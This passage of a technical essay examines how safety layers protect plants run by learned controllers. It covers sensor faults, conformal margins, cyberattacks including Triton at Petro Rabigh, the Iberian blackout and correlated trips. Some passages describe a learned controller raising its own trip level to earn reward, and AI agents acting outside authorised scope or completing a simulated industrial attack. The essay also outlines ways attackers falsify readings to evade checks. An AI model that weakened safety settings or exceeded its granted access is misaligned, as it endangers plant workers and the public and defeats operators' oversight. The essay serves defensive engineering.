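At Texas City this check would have worked even though a second instrument, the outflow meter, was faulty. The meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the column when almost nothing was, but 20,000 barrels a day were going in. The CSB criticises the control room display for not making the imbalance clear.

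The check is much better at finding sudden faults than slow ones. If the gauge freezes while the tank is filling at full inflow with the outflow stopped, the calculated level moves 20 cm away from the reading in 20 seconds. But an error of 1 per cent in a flow of 10 litres a second adds up to 18 cm in an hour, so over longer periods nobody can distinguish a gauge that has drifted by 20 cm from a slightly inaccurate flow meter. A second gauge of a different type would help more with slow faults.

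False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring the assumptions. A detector that runs every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 interrupts the plant almost daily. The response to an alarm must also not rely on the assumption that failed. If a tank's gauge is wrong, switching to a fallback controller that reads the same gauge does not help.

### Conformal prediction

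Conformal prediction turns past forecasting errors into a margin with a stated chance of failure. Suppose engineers have timed 99 closings of the tank's valve and noted how far each exceeded the forecast. They add the 95th smallest of these errors to the next forecast. The next closing has at most a 5 per cent chance of taking longer than this total.

The method does not require a model of the valve, but it assumes that the closing times are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Wear breaks this assumption. If the valve closes a little more slowly each time, the next closing is slower than all 99 before it, and a margin that should fail 5 per cent of the time fails every time.

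Small failure rates also require a lot of data. A 0.5 per cent chance, like the one for the tank's trip, requires at least 199 past closings. At four tests a year, collecting them would take about 50 years, and few valves stay the same for that long.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use the method to decide whether a trained controller should run at all. They tested it on simulations of a paper machine and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant benchmark. A program predicts how often the controller will fail under a specified mix of normal and stressed conditions, then adds a margin based on its prediction errors for 500 other controllers. The controller may run if the total is at most 5 per cent. In doubtful cases, a conventional controller stays in control of the plant.

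Of the controllers approved this way, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The theoretical guarantee is only that the chance of approving an unsafe controller is at most 10 per cent, and a controller classed as "safe" may still fail in one scenario out of 20. This is a sensible test before running a controller behind other protection, but it is far too weak to replace that protection. Jang and colleagues also list what would break the guarantee, including biased selection of controllers, which occurs when an owner retrains 20 times and submits the most promising result.

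Some versions adjust the margin during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares an adjustable switching threshold with a fixed one in unfamiliar conditions. In a simulated driving task, the car with the adjustable threshold had as few as a seventh as many violations as with the fixed one, but reached up to 30 per cent fewer goals. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a conformal bound for systems whose properties change in ways the controller cannot observe directly. This kind of adjustment relies on recent errors, so the plant has to withstand those errors before the margin can adapt.

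### Re-estimating the model

The successful filter in the drone simulation used 11,341 models with different loads, winds and air resistance. Every 0.02 seconds, it compared each model's predictions with the drone's actual movement over the previous 0.1 seconds. It then chose a command that was safe under the best-fitting model or, in a more cautious version, under every model that fitted nearly as well.

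AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that this is safe under several conditions, mainly that the bank contains a model at least as pessimistic as reality, that the filter keeps that model, and that a permitted command exists. The filter cannot check whether it has kept that model, because it cannot identify which one it is. The 26 clean runs are also limited evidence, because they rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

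The method is harder to use on the tank's valve. A drone collects new data about the wind 50 times a second, while a valve that has stood open for a month has provided no data in that time on how fast it closes. Until the valve moves, a cautious filter has to use the slowest closing time in the bank, so its margin is fixed again.

The approach is more promising for slower and better-measured equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a working data centre's cooling system, kept up to date with sensor data. Each candidate controller runs in the simulation first, and experts check it before it reaches the plant. The team reports energy savings of up to 4.09 per cent over conventional control, with no breach of the service limits. But if a sensor drifts, the updates can fit the simulation to the faulty readings, so someone still has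 to calibrate the sensors independently.

### Tests and reviews after a change

Proof tests can check the assumptions directly. For the tank, technicians would time how long the valve takes to close fully, not just confirm that it moves. Frequent tests also allow smaller margins. If the valve slows by 30 seconds a year and technicians restore it at every test, yearly testing requires an allowance of 15 cm, while quarterly testing requires about 4 cm. However, more frequent testing causes more interruptions and wear.

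A test of a safety device has to resemble the real event. At Texas City, technicians tested the drum's high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This could not reveal that the float had a hole in it and had filled with liquid. Raising the liquid level in the float's chamber, as the manufacturer recommended, would have tested whether the float still floated.

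Proof tests don't detect deliberate changes to the plant that invalidate the safety layer's assumptions. Suppose the owner replaces a pump that delivers 20 litres a second with one that delivers 25. The valve still closes in 60 seconds, but the level now rises 0.5 m after the order to close, so a trip at 2.6 m lets it reach 3.1 m. Plants guard against this with management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment or procedures. The CSB found that the Texas City refinery had applied its own policy badly. For example, it had restarted the unit with a broken vent valve without the required review.

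Such reviews can also leave out organisational changes. In March 2025, the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reported that 25 of the agency's 26 recommendations were closed. In the one still open, the CSB asks the US workplace safety regulator to require reviews of staffing changes, reorganisations and budget cuts that could affect process safety.

Retraining a controller could also go unnoticed, since no pipe or valve changes. The proof behind a correct safety layer still holds, but retraining may change how often the controller causes a demand on the trip, how heavily it uses the valves and which combinations of commands it sends. Engineers can compare the old and new versions on the same simulated fillings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version causes less than one demand a year, they need about three simulated years without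 one, in a simulation that uses the valve's current closing time and the gauge's current error.

Retraining also replaces the controller with a version that has no operating history. The networks in the Trane trials were retrained daily, so no version ever ran for more than a day. For a controller near a severe hazard, the owner could freeze the network and retrain it once a quarter, just after the valve test. Engineers would then review the controller with fresh measurements of the equipment that protects the plant from it.

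## When measurements or the safety layer are attacked

Nobody chooses when a worn valve slows or an ageing gauge drifts, but an attacker can choose which reading to falsify, by how much, and when, for example at night while the tank is filling at full flow and the next unit has stopped drawing from it. The failure rates used in safety calculations don't cover deliberate attacks. The tank's trip fails on 0.5 per cent of demands because its parts break at random, but it will fail every time if someone disables it before filling the tank.

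If an attack reaches only the learned controller, all five premises still hold, and the proof already covers the most harmful commands the controller can send. The safety layer is at risk when the attack also breaks a premise.

| What the attacker does | Premise that fails | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies measurements that the controller and the layer both use | The layer measures the true state | The shared gauge shows 2 m while the tank fills to the rim |
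| Sends harmful commands that stay inside every limit | The limits describe every hazard that matters | The filling valve opens and closes all day until it sticks |
| Changes the layer itself | Whatever alters the controller cannot also alter the layer | The trip level moves from 2.6 m to 3.5 m, above the rim |

### False measurements

Suppose the controller and the safety layer read the same gauge over the plant's network, and an attacker makes the reading stay at 2 m. The safety layer then never closes the valve. At full inflow with the outflow stopped, the level rises 1 cm per second, so the tank overflows 100 seconds after the true level passes 2 m. The operators see a steady level and have no reason to step in.

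The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. The operators saw normal readings while this was happening.

*Adversarial regression* looks for attacks by predicting measurements from one another. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) tests it on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which Jang and colleagues also used as a benchmark. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 variables that the control system can adjust. The simulated attacker sees all the measurements and commands and adds a chosen error to the measurements. In one example, these false readings alone drive the plant to an unsafe state, which shows up in the reactor pressure. Conventional local loops ran the plant, so the attack worked without a learned controller.

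Comparing the tank's gauge with its flow meters helps against attacks as well as accidental faults. But if an alarm stops the filling when the two differ by 20 cm, an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the gauge reading 19 cm too low. The safety layer then orders the valve to close at a true level of 2.79 m, the level reaches 3.19 m, and 380 litres spill. Engineers can prevent this by assuming the full 20 cm error will occur and lowering the trip level by that amount, to 2.4 m, which reduces usable storage by 400 litres.

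This margin works only over short periods. Small errors in the flow meters add up, so the calculated level has to be reset to the gauge reading every hour or so. An attacker who lowers the gauge reading by another 19 cm each time could make it almost a metre too low after five hours. An attacker who can also change the flow readings could make them match the false level immediately. The check therefore needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot change.

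### Learned controllers with altered inputs

The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts attacks by the part of the learning process they alter. Most change what the controller observes, and fewer change its actions or the score it learns from.

Small changes to many observations can have a large combined effect. Suppose a controller reads 50 measurements, as in the Trane trials, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Near its present operating point, the command changes by

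w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₅₀δ₅₀

where δᵢ is the error in measurement i and wᵢ is the controller's sensitivity to it. If every sensitivity is 0.2 in size and every error is 1 per cent of the range, random errors partly cancel and typically move the command by 1.4 per cent of its range. An attacker who gives each error the right sign moves it by 50 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 10 per cent. Seven times the effect comes from errors that each look like ordinary noise. A real network is not linear, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

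Opening the tank's valve 10 per cent further hardly matters if the safety layer has its own gauge, because the layer can handle any valve opening. Layers that rely on the controller's inputs are more vulnerable. In the Trane trials, the forecasts behind the 24 constraints on measurements also used the plant's sensors, so false readings could have corrupted both the choice of action and the check on it.

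A controller that keeps learning, like the network retrained daily in those trials, would also train on the falsified records and might keep making bad decisions after the sensors were correct again. The proof behind the layer would still hold, but the trip might have to act more often.

Research on attacked controllers gives only partial evidence about plants. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) uses a simplified linear model of the Tennessee Eastman process, with eight state variables and four inputs, to test a controller that learns as it runs. In one test, a denial-of-service attack temporarily cancels the controller's effect on the plant. The paper reports the result as regret, which measures how much worse the controller performed than the best fixed controller chosen in hindsight.

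Regret is a poor measure of physical safety because it adds up losses over time, and a brief accident may hardly change the total. The real process is unstable without control, so the length of the attack matters a great deal. If a deviation starts at one eighth of the distance to a limit and doubles every five minutes, the plant reaches the limit after 15 minutes without control. A safety trip with its own sensor and valve would have that long to act, however badly the controller performed.

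*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) puts a protective layer around attacked controllers in simulated robots. When a detector finds signs of an attack, a shield takes over to prevent unsafe motion. The detector learns from examples of attacks, so the paper requires the shield to work against unfamiliar attacks too. A fixed trip doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it reacts to the level in the tank.

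A more useful experiment for plant owners would be to run a learned controller on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and falsify its measurements by 1, 5 and 20 per cent. Engineers would run each test once with a safety trip that reads the falsified sensors and once with a trip that has its own sensors. The difference in accidents would show how many the separate sensors prevent.

### Harmful commands that stay inside every limit

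An attacker who controls the learned controller and knows the layer's limits can do anything the limits allow, including spoiling the product, wearing out valves and filling two tanks at once so that neither has room for the other's liquid. In a plant like the one in the Trane trials, engineers have to make sure that all 4,096 combinations of extreme settings are safe, because an attacker needs to find only one dangerous combination.

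Knowing the limits helps an attacker less when the safe set is well chosen. An attacker who knows that the tank's trip acts at 2.6 m can hold the level at 2.59 m indefinitely, but the valve can still close in time. They can also force a trip whenever they want, which interrupts production. That may be all they are after, and in some plants an abrupt shutdown is itself dangerous.

An attacker could also force trips repeatedly and hope that one fails. Suppose the tank fills ten times a day and the attacker runs every filling up to the trip level for a month. The trip has a 0.5 per cent chance of having already failed by the first demand. At 4.1 dangerous failures per million hours, the trip has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing during the month. The attacker's chance of causing an overflow is therefore only about 0.8 per cent, as long as they cannot tamper with the trip.

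This leaves out wear, which matters because proof tests alone would take more than 80 years to close the shut-off valve 300 times. But the attack also depends on people at the plant resetting the trip 300 times without asking why. The first unexplained trip should start an investigation that considers an attack. The first investigation at a Saudi refinery in 2017 failed to detect that an attack had taken place.

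### Triton: an attack on a safety instrumented system

In 2017, intruders installed malware on some of the Schneider Electric Triconex controllers in the safety instrumented system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Researchers named the malware Triton or Trisis. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) calls this the first industrial control attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

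The controllers monitored burners and sulphur recovery, among other things. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

#### The separation that should have existed

*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, summarises Schneider Electric's advice to customers on separating safety from control. The safety controllers should be in locked cabinets and on an isolated network, and the workstations that program them should never connect to any other network. Each controller also has a physical key switch, which engineers turn to "program" to load new logic and back to "run" afterwards. New logic cannot be loaded while the switch is in the "run" position.

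Several of these barriers were missing or open at Petro Rabigh. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that the intruders had entered the company's business network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. From there they reached an engineering workstation in the distributed control system that was also connected to the safety controllers. The keys were the last barrier, and the trade news service E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program" mode.

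In the Purdue model, the intruders moved from the business levels at the top down to the controllers at level 1. The plant had separate devices for control and safety, but the workstation connected the two layers, which might have looked independent on an equipment diagram.

#### Two shutdowns

On 2 June 2017, one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months. At 19:43 on 4 August, six safety controllers started a shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory says the whole facility stopped, while E&E News says only part of it did. The outage lasted ten days and cost an estimated 938,000 dollars in revenue.

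The control room staff noticed nothing unusual in the process that August evening. The trip had come from inside the safety controllers. Each controller has several processors that run the same program, and investigators found that the code in these processors had failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. Engineers design such controllers to move the plant to a safe state when they detect an internal fault, so the attackers' mistake shut down the refinery and led investigators to the malware.

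The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The indictment alleges that he and others designed the Triton malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested these allegations. The US government has also publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

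#### What the attackers never achieved

Nobody reported physical damage or a gas release. The attackers never ran the plant in a dangerous condition with its safety system disabled. ICS-CERT explains that the safety system does not control the process, so degrading it doesn't make a correctly functioning process misbehave. Harm becomes possible only when an attacker degrades both the safety system and the process.

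The group may have been close to controlling both the plant's safety system and its distributed control system. CyberScoop quotes the US Treasury as accusing the group of also trying to disrupt the control system. According to E&E News, investigators took the access to the safety system as a sign that the control system had been breached too. But access alone does not give attackers the knowledge needed to cause a particular accident, and it is unclear from the public record how far the group had got.

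The Triton case is mixed evidence about fixed safety layers. The self-check stopped the plant before the process was in danger, and it did so without anyone knowing that Triton existed. But it worked because Triton had bugs. A check that compares processors with each other can detect a change that makes them differ, but it would probably accept the same working change in all of them. ICS-CERT saw no reason to assume that Triton still had the bugs.

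If Triton had succeeded, it could have been dangerous even without a second attack. If someone only disables the storage tank's trip, without anyone noticing, the tank overflows every time ordinary control fails. That raises the overflow rate from once in 2,000 years to once in ten. With a learned controller that causes one demand on the trip a year, the tank overflows about once a year.

### Which defences restore which premise

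Separate wiring can make it safe again to assume that the layer measures the true state. If the tank's float switch is wired directly to a relay that closes the shut-off valve, no message on the plant's network can change what the relay receives, so an attacker has to go to the tank. A second gauge that reports over the same network as the first helps against an accidental fault, but the same intruder may be able to falsify both. Physical consistency checks help to detect false readings, and they are much more effective when one of the measurements has its own wiring.

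A mechanical device can still act even if someone has changed every program in the plant. A relief valve has no settings that anyone can reach over a network. For the open tank, an overflow pipe to a spare vessel could serve the same purpose. A plate in the filling line, with a hole that passes at most 0.01 m³/s, would act as a command limit that no software can remove. A fully open valve would still need 60 seconds to close, and the plate would set the flow for the first half of that time. After the order to close, the level would rise up to 0.2 m in the first 40 seconds and at most 0.075 m in the last 30, so the trip could be set as high as 2.725 m. But every filling would take at least twice as long as it does at full flow now.

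These devices have to be large enough for the worst case. At Texas City, the relief valves opened as intended and sent liquid to a drum that could not hold it. An attacker who knows the capacity of a relief system will look for a way to exceed it. Engineers should therefore size the system for the worst flows the equipment can physically deliver, including combinations that no operator would order.

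#### One-way links

The premise that an attack on the controller cannot alter the safety layer holds only if the data paths between them are controlled, for example with a one-way data link. Typically, a transmitter on the safety network sends light through a fibre to a receiver on the control network, and there is no hardware to send anything back. A supervisory controller can then read the trip's gauge, the position of its valve and the results of its tests, but cannot write to any of them. The FBI recommends such a gateway for programs that need data from a safety system. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) recommends one-way links for control networks in general, where possible.

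A firewall is weaker than a one-way link because it is a program whose rules someone can get wrong, as happened at Petro Rabigh. But a one-way link protects only the connection where it is installed. Data can also enter on a USB stick or a technician's laptop, or through a workstation that someone has connected to both sides of the link. The FBI therefore advises plants to scan removable media before use and to keep the safety workstations off every other network.

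#### Hardware locks

A key switch in the right position prevents changes to the safety logic even if an intruder has reached the safety network. But at some plants engineers have to reprogram the safety system fairly often. If they turn the key to "program" for eight hours four times a year, the controller is open to changes for 0.4 per cent of the time. If someone forgets to turn the key back, the controller stays open to changes. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in "program" mode.

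A patient intruder can wait for one of those four occasions. The group at Petro Rabigh was in the network for about three months, roughly the interval between occasions. Turning the key back also does not undo a change that someone has already made. After each reprogramming, engineers should compare the controller's logic with an approved offline copy and then test the trip itself. The test helps because an altered controller could report the approved program while running another, and it is harder to fake a valve closing when the float rises.

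ICS-CERT warned that none of the measures it listed against Triton was a complete solution. Plants need several because each measure fails in different circumstances. If a technician brings in an infected laptop, a one-way link does not help, but the key switch on the controller does, as long as it is set to "run".

### Controllers that can change engineering settings

Some settings affect only performance. If a learned controller is allowed to change the two tuning numbers of the tank's level loop, it can make the loop slow or unstable, but the trip still works. The trip may have to act more often, and the owner has to include that in the risk calculation.

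Other settings, such as the trip level, are part of the safety layer, and the proof assumes they are fixed. If the controller can change them, the proof no longer applies. The settings become part of the plant's state, and the layer has to keep the plant safe for every value the controller could choose. A single bad value within the permitted range breaks the guarantee. For example, if the trip level is set to 3.5 m, half a metre above the tank's rim, the tank will overflow before the layer trips.

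The safety layer can be weakened without an attacker. If a controller is rewarded for stored liquid and can change the trip level, it gains 200 litres for every 10 cm it raises the trip, so training will favour raising it. Some other permissions have the same effect less visibly. Adding 0.3 m to the assumed zero of the gauge can have the same effect as raising the trip by 0.3 m. If the controller can set the valve's closing time in a safety filter to 30 seconds when the valve really takes 60, the filter will not act until the level reaches 2.75 m, and at full inflow the level will rise to 3.15 m. Permission to bypass a trip for maintenance lets the controller remove it altogether.

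There is a safe way to grant some of this access. The layer can use

trip level = min(controller's value, 2.6 m)

with the 2.6 m stored where the controller cannot write. The controller may then make the trip more cautious, for example when it expects the downstream unit to stop, but never less so. A controller that chooses 0.5 m will cause needless shutdowns, so this suits only plants in which stopping is safe.

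A program has whatever access its connections allow, even if nobody intended to grant it. A network that outputs 12 setpoints cannot log in to a workstation, but a general-purpose AI agent that an owner uses to tune loops or edit control programs might. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

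An instruction not to touch the safety system is therefore a weak barrier, because it relies on the same program that the safety layer is meant to constrain. The owner should give a learned controller or agent write access only to setpoints within fixed ranges, and let it read the safety system's data through a one-way link. If the controller or agent calculates that a trip level could safely be higher, it can send the calculation to an engineer. Trip levels should rarely change, so the owner loses little by requiring that each change be reviewed and then made by a person with a key at the cabinet.

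## When stopping is not safe

The fourth premise is that the plant has a safe state to go to. This is true of equipment such as a tank, which can be left with its inlet shut for days while someone finds out what went wrong. It is not true of plants that have to keep running, and it can fail for a group of plants even when each one has a safe state.

### Plants that have to keep running

A nuclear reactor still produces heat after its chain reaction has stopped, because the products of fission continue to decay. This heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about 1 per cent an hour later. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW, 1 per cent is 30 MW, enough to boil away 13 litres of water a second, so cooling must continue after shutdown. Stopping the stirrer in some chemical reactors is also dangerous, because unreacted ingredients left in the vessel may react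 later all at once.

When a data centre's cooling stops, operators may have only minutes to act. In a hall with 1,000 m³ of air and servers that give off 700 kW, the air would warm by 1°C every 1.7 seconds if it alone absorbed the heat. The actual warming is much slower because the hall's metal and concrete absorb heat too. Shutting down the servers as well protects the equipment but cuts off the customers' service.

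A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand at every moment. One power station can disconnect safely if the others make up the difference. If they all disconnect, their turbines and transformers are safe, but hospitals, trains and the cooling pumps of other plants lose power.

Even where a stopped plant is safe, shutting it down and restarting it can be dangerous. If hot metal cools and contracts too fast, its joints may leak. During a restart, conditions pass through ranges that the instruments were not built to measure, as they did at Texas City. Operators may also have to bypass some protection, because a trip that stops a pump at low flow would otherwise stop it as soon as it started.

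An unnecessary trip therefore costs more than lost production. Suppose a more sensitive trip would halve the tank's overflow rate, from 0.0005 to 0.00025 a year, but cause one extra false trip a year. If each restart has a chance s of an equally serious accident, the change makes the plant safer only when

1 × s < 0.00025

or when fewer than one restart in 4,000 goes badly wrong. For a simple tank this is plausible. For a refinery unit that takes a day to restart, an owner should check before making the trip more sensitive.

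### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout the first of its kind because it began with voltage that was too high. The case concerns conventional protection and control, not a learned controller.

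#### Why the voltage rose

Alternating current carries active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth and largely determines the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. A transmission line both produces and absorbs it, and the net amount it produces is roughly

V²B − I²X

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants of the line. When less current flows, the second term shrinks and the voltage rises.

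Grid operators had already reduced the flows that day, cutting exports and reconnecting lines when power began to oscillate across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the fullest press account, these steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage.

Renewable plants in Spain could not correct this because the rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant that produces 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, when the grid may need it to absorb more. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an account by British energy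 researchers.

Two other defences also fell short. Several large conventional power stations met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

#### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event | Change (MW) |
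|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 |
| Same minute | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| Same minute | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar systems switch off | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
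| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | not given |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | not given |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops | not given |

Bialek (2026), a power systems researcher at Imperial College London, points out that the first three changes opened a gap of about 1 GW within a minute. The panel puts the total loss of generation at more than 2.5 GW, which matches the sum of the table's rows excluding the first.

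Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. No generator in Portugal had disconnected by 12:33:18, yet the whole country lost power seconds later because its grid was connected to Spain's.

#### Which protections worked

Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which happens when demand exceeds generation. The panel found that it acted as designed in both countries. But disconnected customers no longer absorb reactive power, and the lines that served them carry less current, so shedding load can raise the voltage further. Bialek and the think tank Agora Energiewende both describe this effect in the Iberian collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says more cautiously that such schemes sometimes worsen an overvoltage. EPRI is an American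 research institute, and the Spanish electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review.

The protection on the lines to France also worked as designed, disconnecting them once the two grids had fallen out of step. This protected the rest of the European grid but left Spain and Portugal without its support.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Even so, overvoltage protection disconnected some power plants too early in the 2025 Iberian blackout. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that some protections were set below the legal limits and others acted without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds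 that some measured the voltage somewhere other than the point where the plant joined the grid.

The first large disconnection shows why it matters where voltage is measured. The grid side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV, well inside the limit. *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) reports that the protection that acted was on the other side, which runs at a nominal 220 kV. That protection may have measured the voltage there correctly and still have removed 355 MW that the grid needed. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, gives the last readings at Badajoz as between 429.9 and 434.0 kV.

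It is still unclear how many plants disconnected wrongly. Some owners had no fault records, and Bialek notes that the causes of many disconnections remain unknown. Red Eléctrica insists it did not fail. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, though the panel did not assign liability. More spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the grid synchronized.

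#### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. A few can start without it, and operators use these to build up small islands of supply that they later join together. Several attempts to do this failed in Spain, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00. Spain's regulator has since warned that the restoration process has never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

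### Data centres that left the grid together

Customers can also disturb the grid by suddenly disconnecting. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, described a case in its *Incident Review* of January 2025. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Demand then fell by about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

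The data centres' own protection, not the grid operator, had moved them to backup power. Some of this equipment counts disturbances, and after three in a minute it switches to the backup supply until someone reconnects it by hand. That rule is sensible for one building, but the grid lost so much demand that its frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to remove equipment that supports the voltage. The grid kept running, but a larger loss of demand might have disconnected generators too.

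### Why separate protection can fail together

The storage tank example shows how this can happen even when every device works correctly. Suppose one pump delivers 0.03 m³/s to three identical tanks with no outflow. Each tank has a trip at 2.6 m, which engineers calculated for an inflow of at most 0.02 m³/s.

1. With all three inlets open, each tank receives 0.01 m³/s, which is well within the assumption.
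2. The first tank reaches 2.6 m and closes. The other two now receive 0.015 m³/s each.
3. The second tank closes. The third receives all 0.03 m³/s, half as much again as its trip was designed for.
4. The third tank reaches 2.6 m and its valve starts to close after 10 seconds. If the flow then falls steadily to zero over 60 seconds, the level rises another 0.6 m, to 3.2 m, and 400 litres spill.

The first two trips protected their own tanks but made the third tank's trip inadequate. The safety layer on tank i keeps the tank's state xᵢ in the safe set Sᵢ as long as the disturbance wᵢ stays within the assumed range Wᵢ. All the tanks are guaranteed to stay safe only if each wᵢ stays in Wᵢ whatever the other layers do. An engineer working on only one tank cannot check this, because it depends on the settings of the other tanks.

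A cascade also depends on how closely the plants' disconnection voltages are spaced. Suppose several power plants are set to disconnect at voltages 0.2 kV apart. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.1 kV, only the first plant disconnects, because the voltage never reaches the next plant's setting. If each raises it by 0.25 kV, every disconnection triggers another until no plants are left. A small change in the grid's ability to absorb reactive power can thus turn a local fault into a blackout, even if the plants' settings stay the same.

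### Many sites with the same controller

The plants in this example respond to a shared voltage, but they could also respond to a shared price. The panel warned that solar plants may abruptly cut their output when prices turn negative, which suddenly changes the flows on the grid. Each owner's decision is reasonable, and owners can make it without a learned controller.

Learned controllers could make such responses more alike. Suppose 100 cooling plants each vary their electricity demand by about 5 MW. If the variations are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total varies by about 5 × √100 = 50 MW. If all 100 run the same neural network and react to the same price or weather forecast, the total can move by 500 MW. A 5 MW command limit at each site would not prevent this. The accounts of working plants described earlier include no such case, so for now the concern is based on how conventional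 equipment has behaved.

A shared fault in the network would be worse than a shared preference, because every site would have the error at the same time. If the owner sends a faulty update to every site one night, all the sites may trip or switch to their fallback controllers the next day.

Owners can reduce the risk by updating a few sites at a time and staggering when they act. If the 100 plants take turns over a five-minute cycle, a change of 500 MW reaches the grid at 1.7 MW a second, which leaves other generators time to respond. The total change is still 500 MW, so the grid operator still needs that much in reserve or a limit on the group as a whole.

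### Learned emergency control of grids

Fixed load shedding did the wrong thing in Spain because it reacted to frequency alone. A controller that used both voltage and frequency might do better, and researchers have tried to train one. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang, Huang and colleagues trained a controller to disconnect load at selected substations after a short circuit had left the voltage too low. It did better than conventional relays on the paper's own score, which penalised both low voltage and disconnected load. They tested it only in simulation, on a standard, simplified 39-node model of the New England grid.

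Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues used the same 39-node model for *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*. They added a training penalty that grows without bound as the voltage approaches its limit. Like other training penalties, it makes the controller more likely to keep the voltage within the limit but cannot guarantee it.

Both controllers learned to deal with low voltage, for which disconnecting load is the right response. In the Spanish blackout of April 2025 the voltage was too high, and disconnecting load would have raised it further. A controller could learn the difference if its training included overvoltage cascades. But Europe had never had a blackout of this kind before, and few people would have thought to simulate one.

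### Alternatives to a full stop

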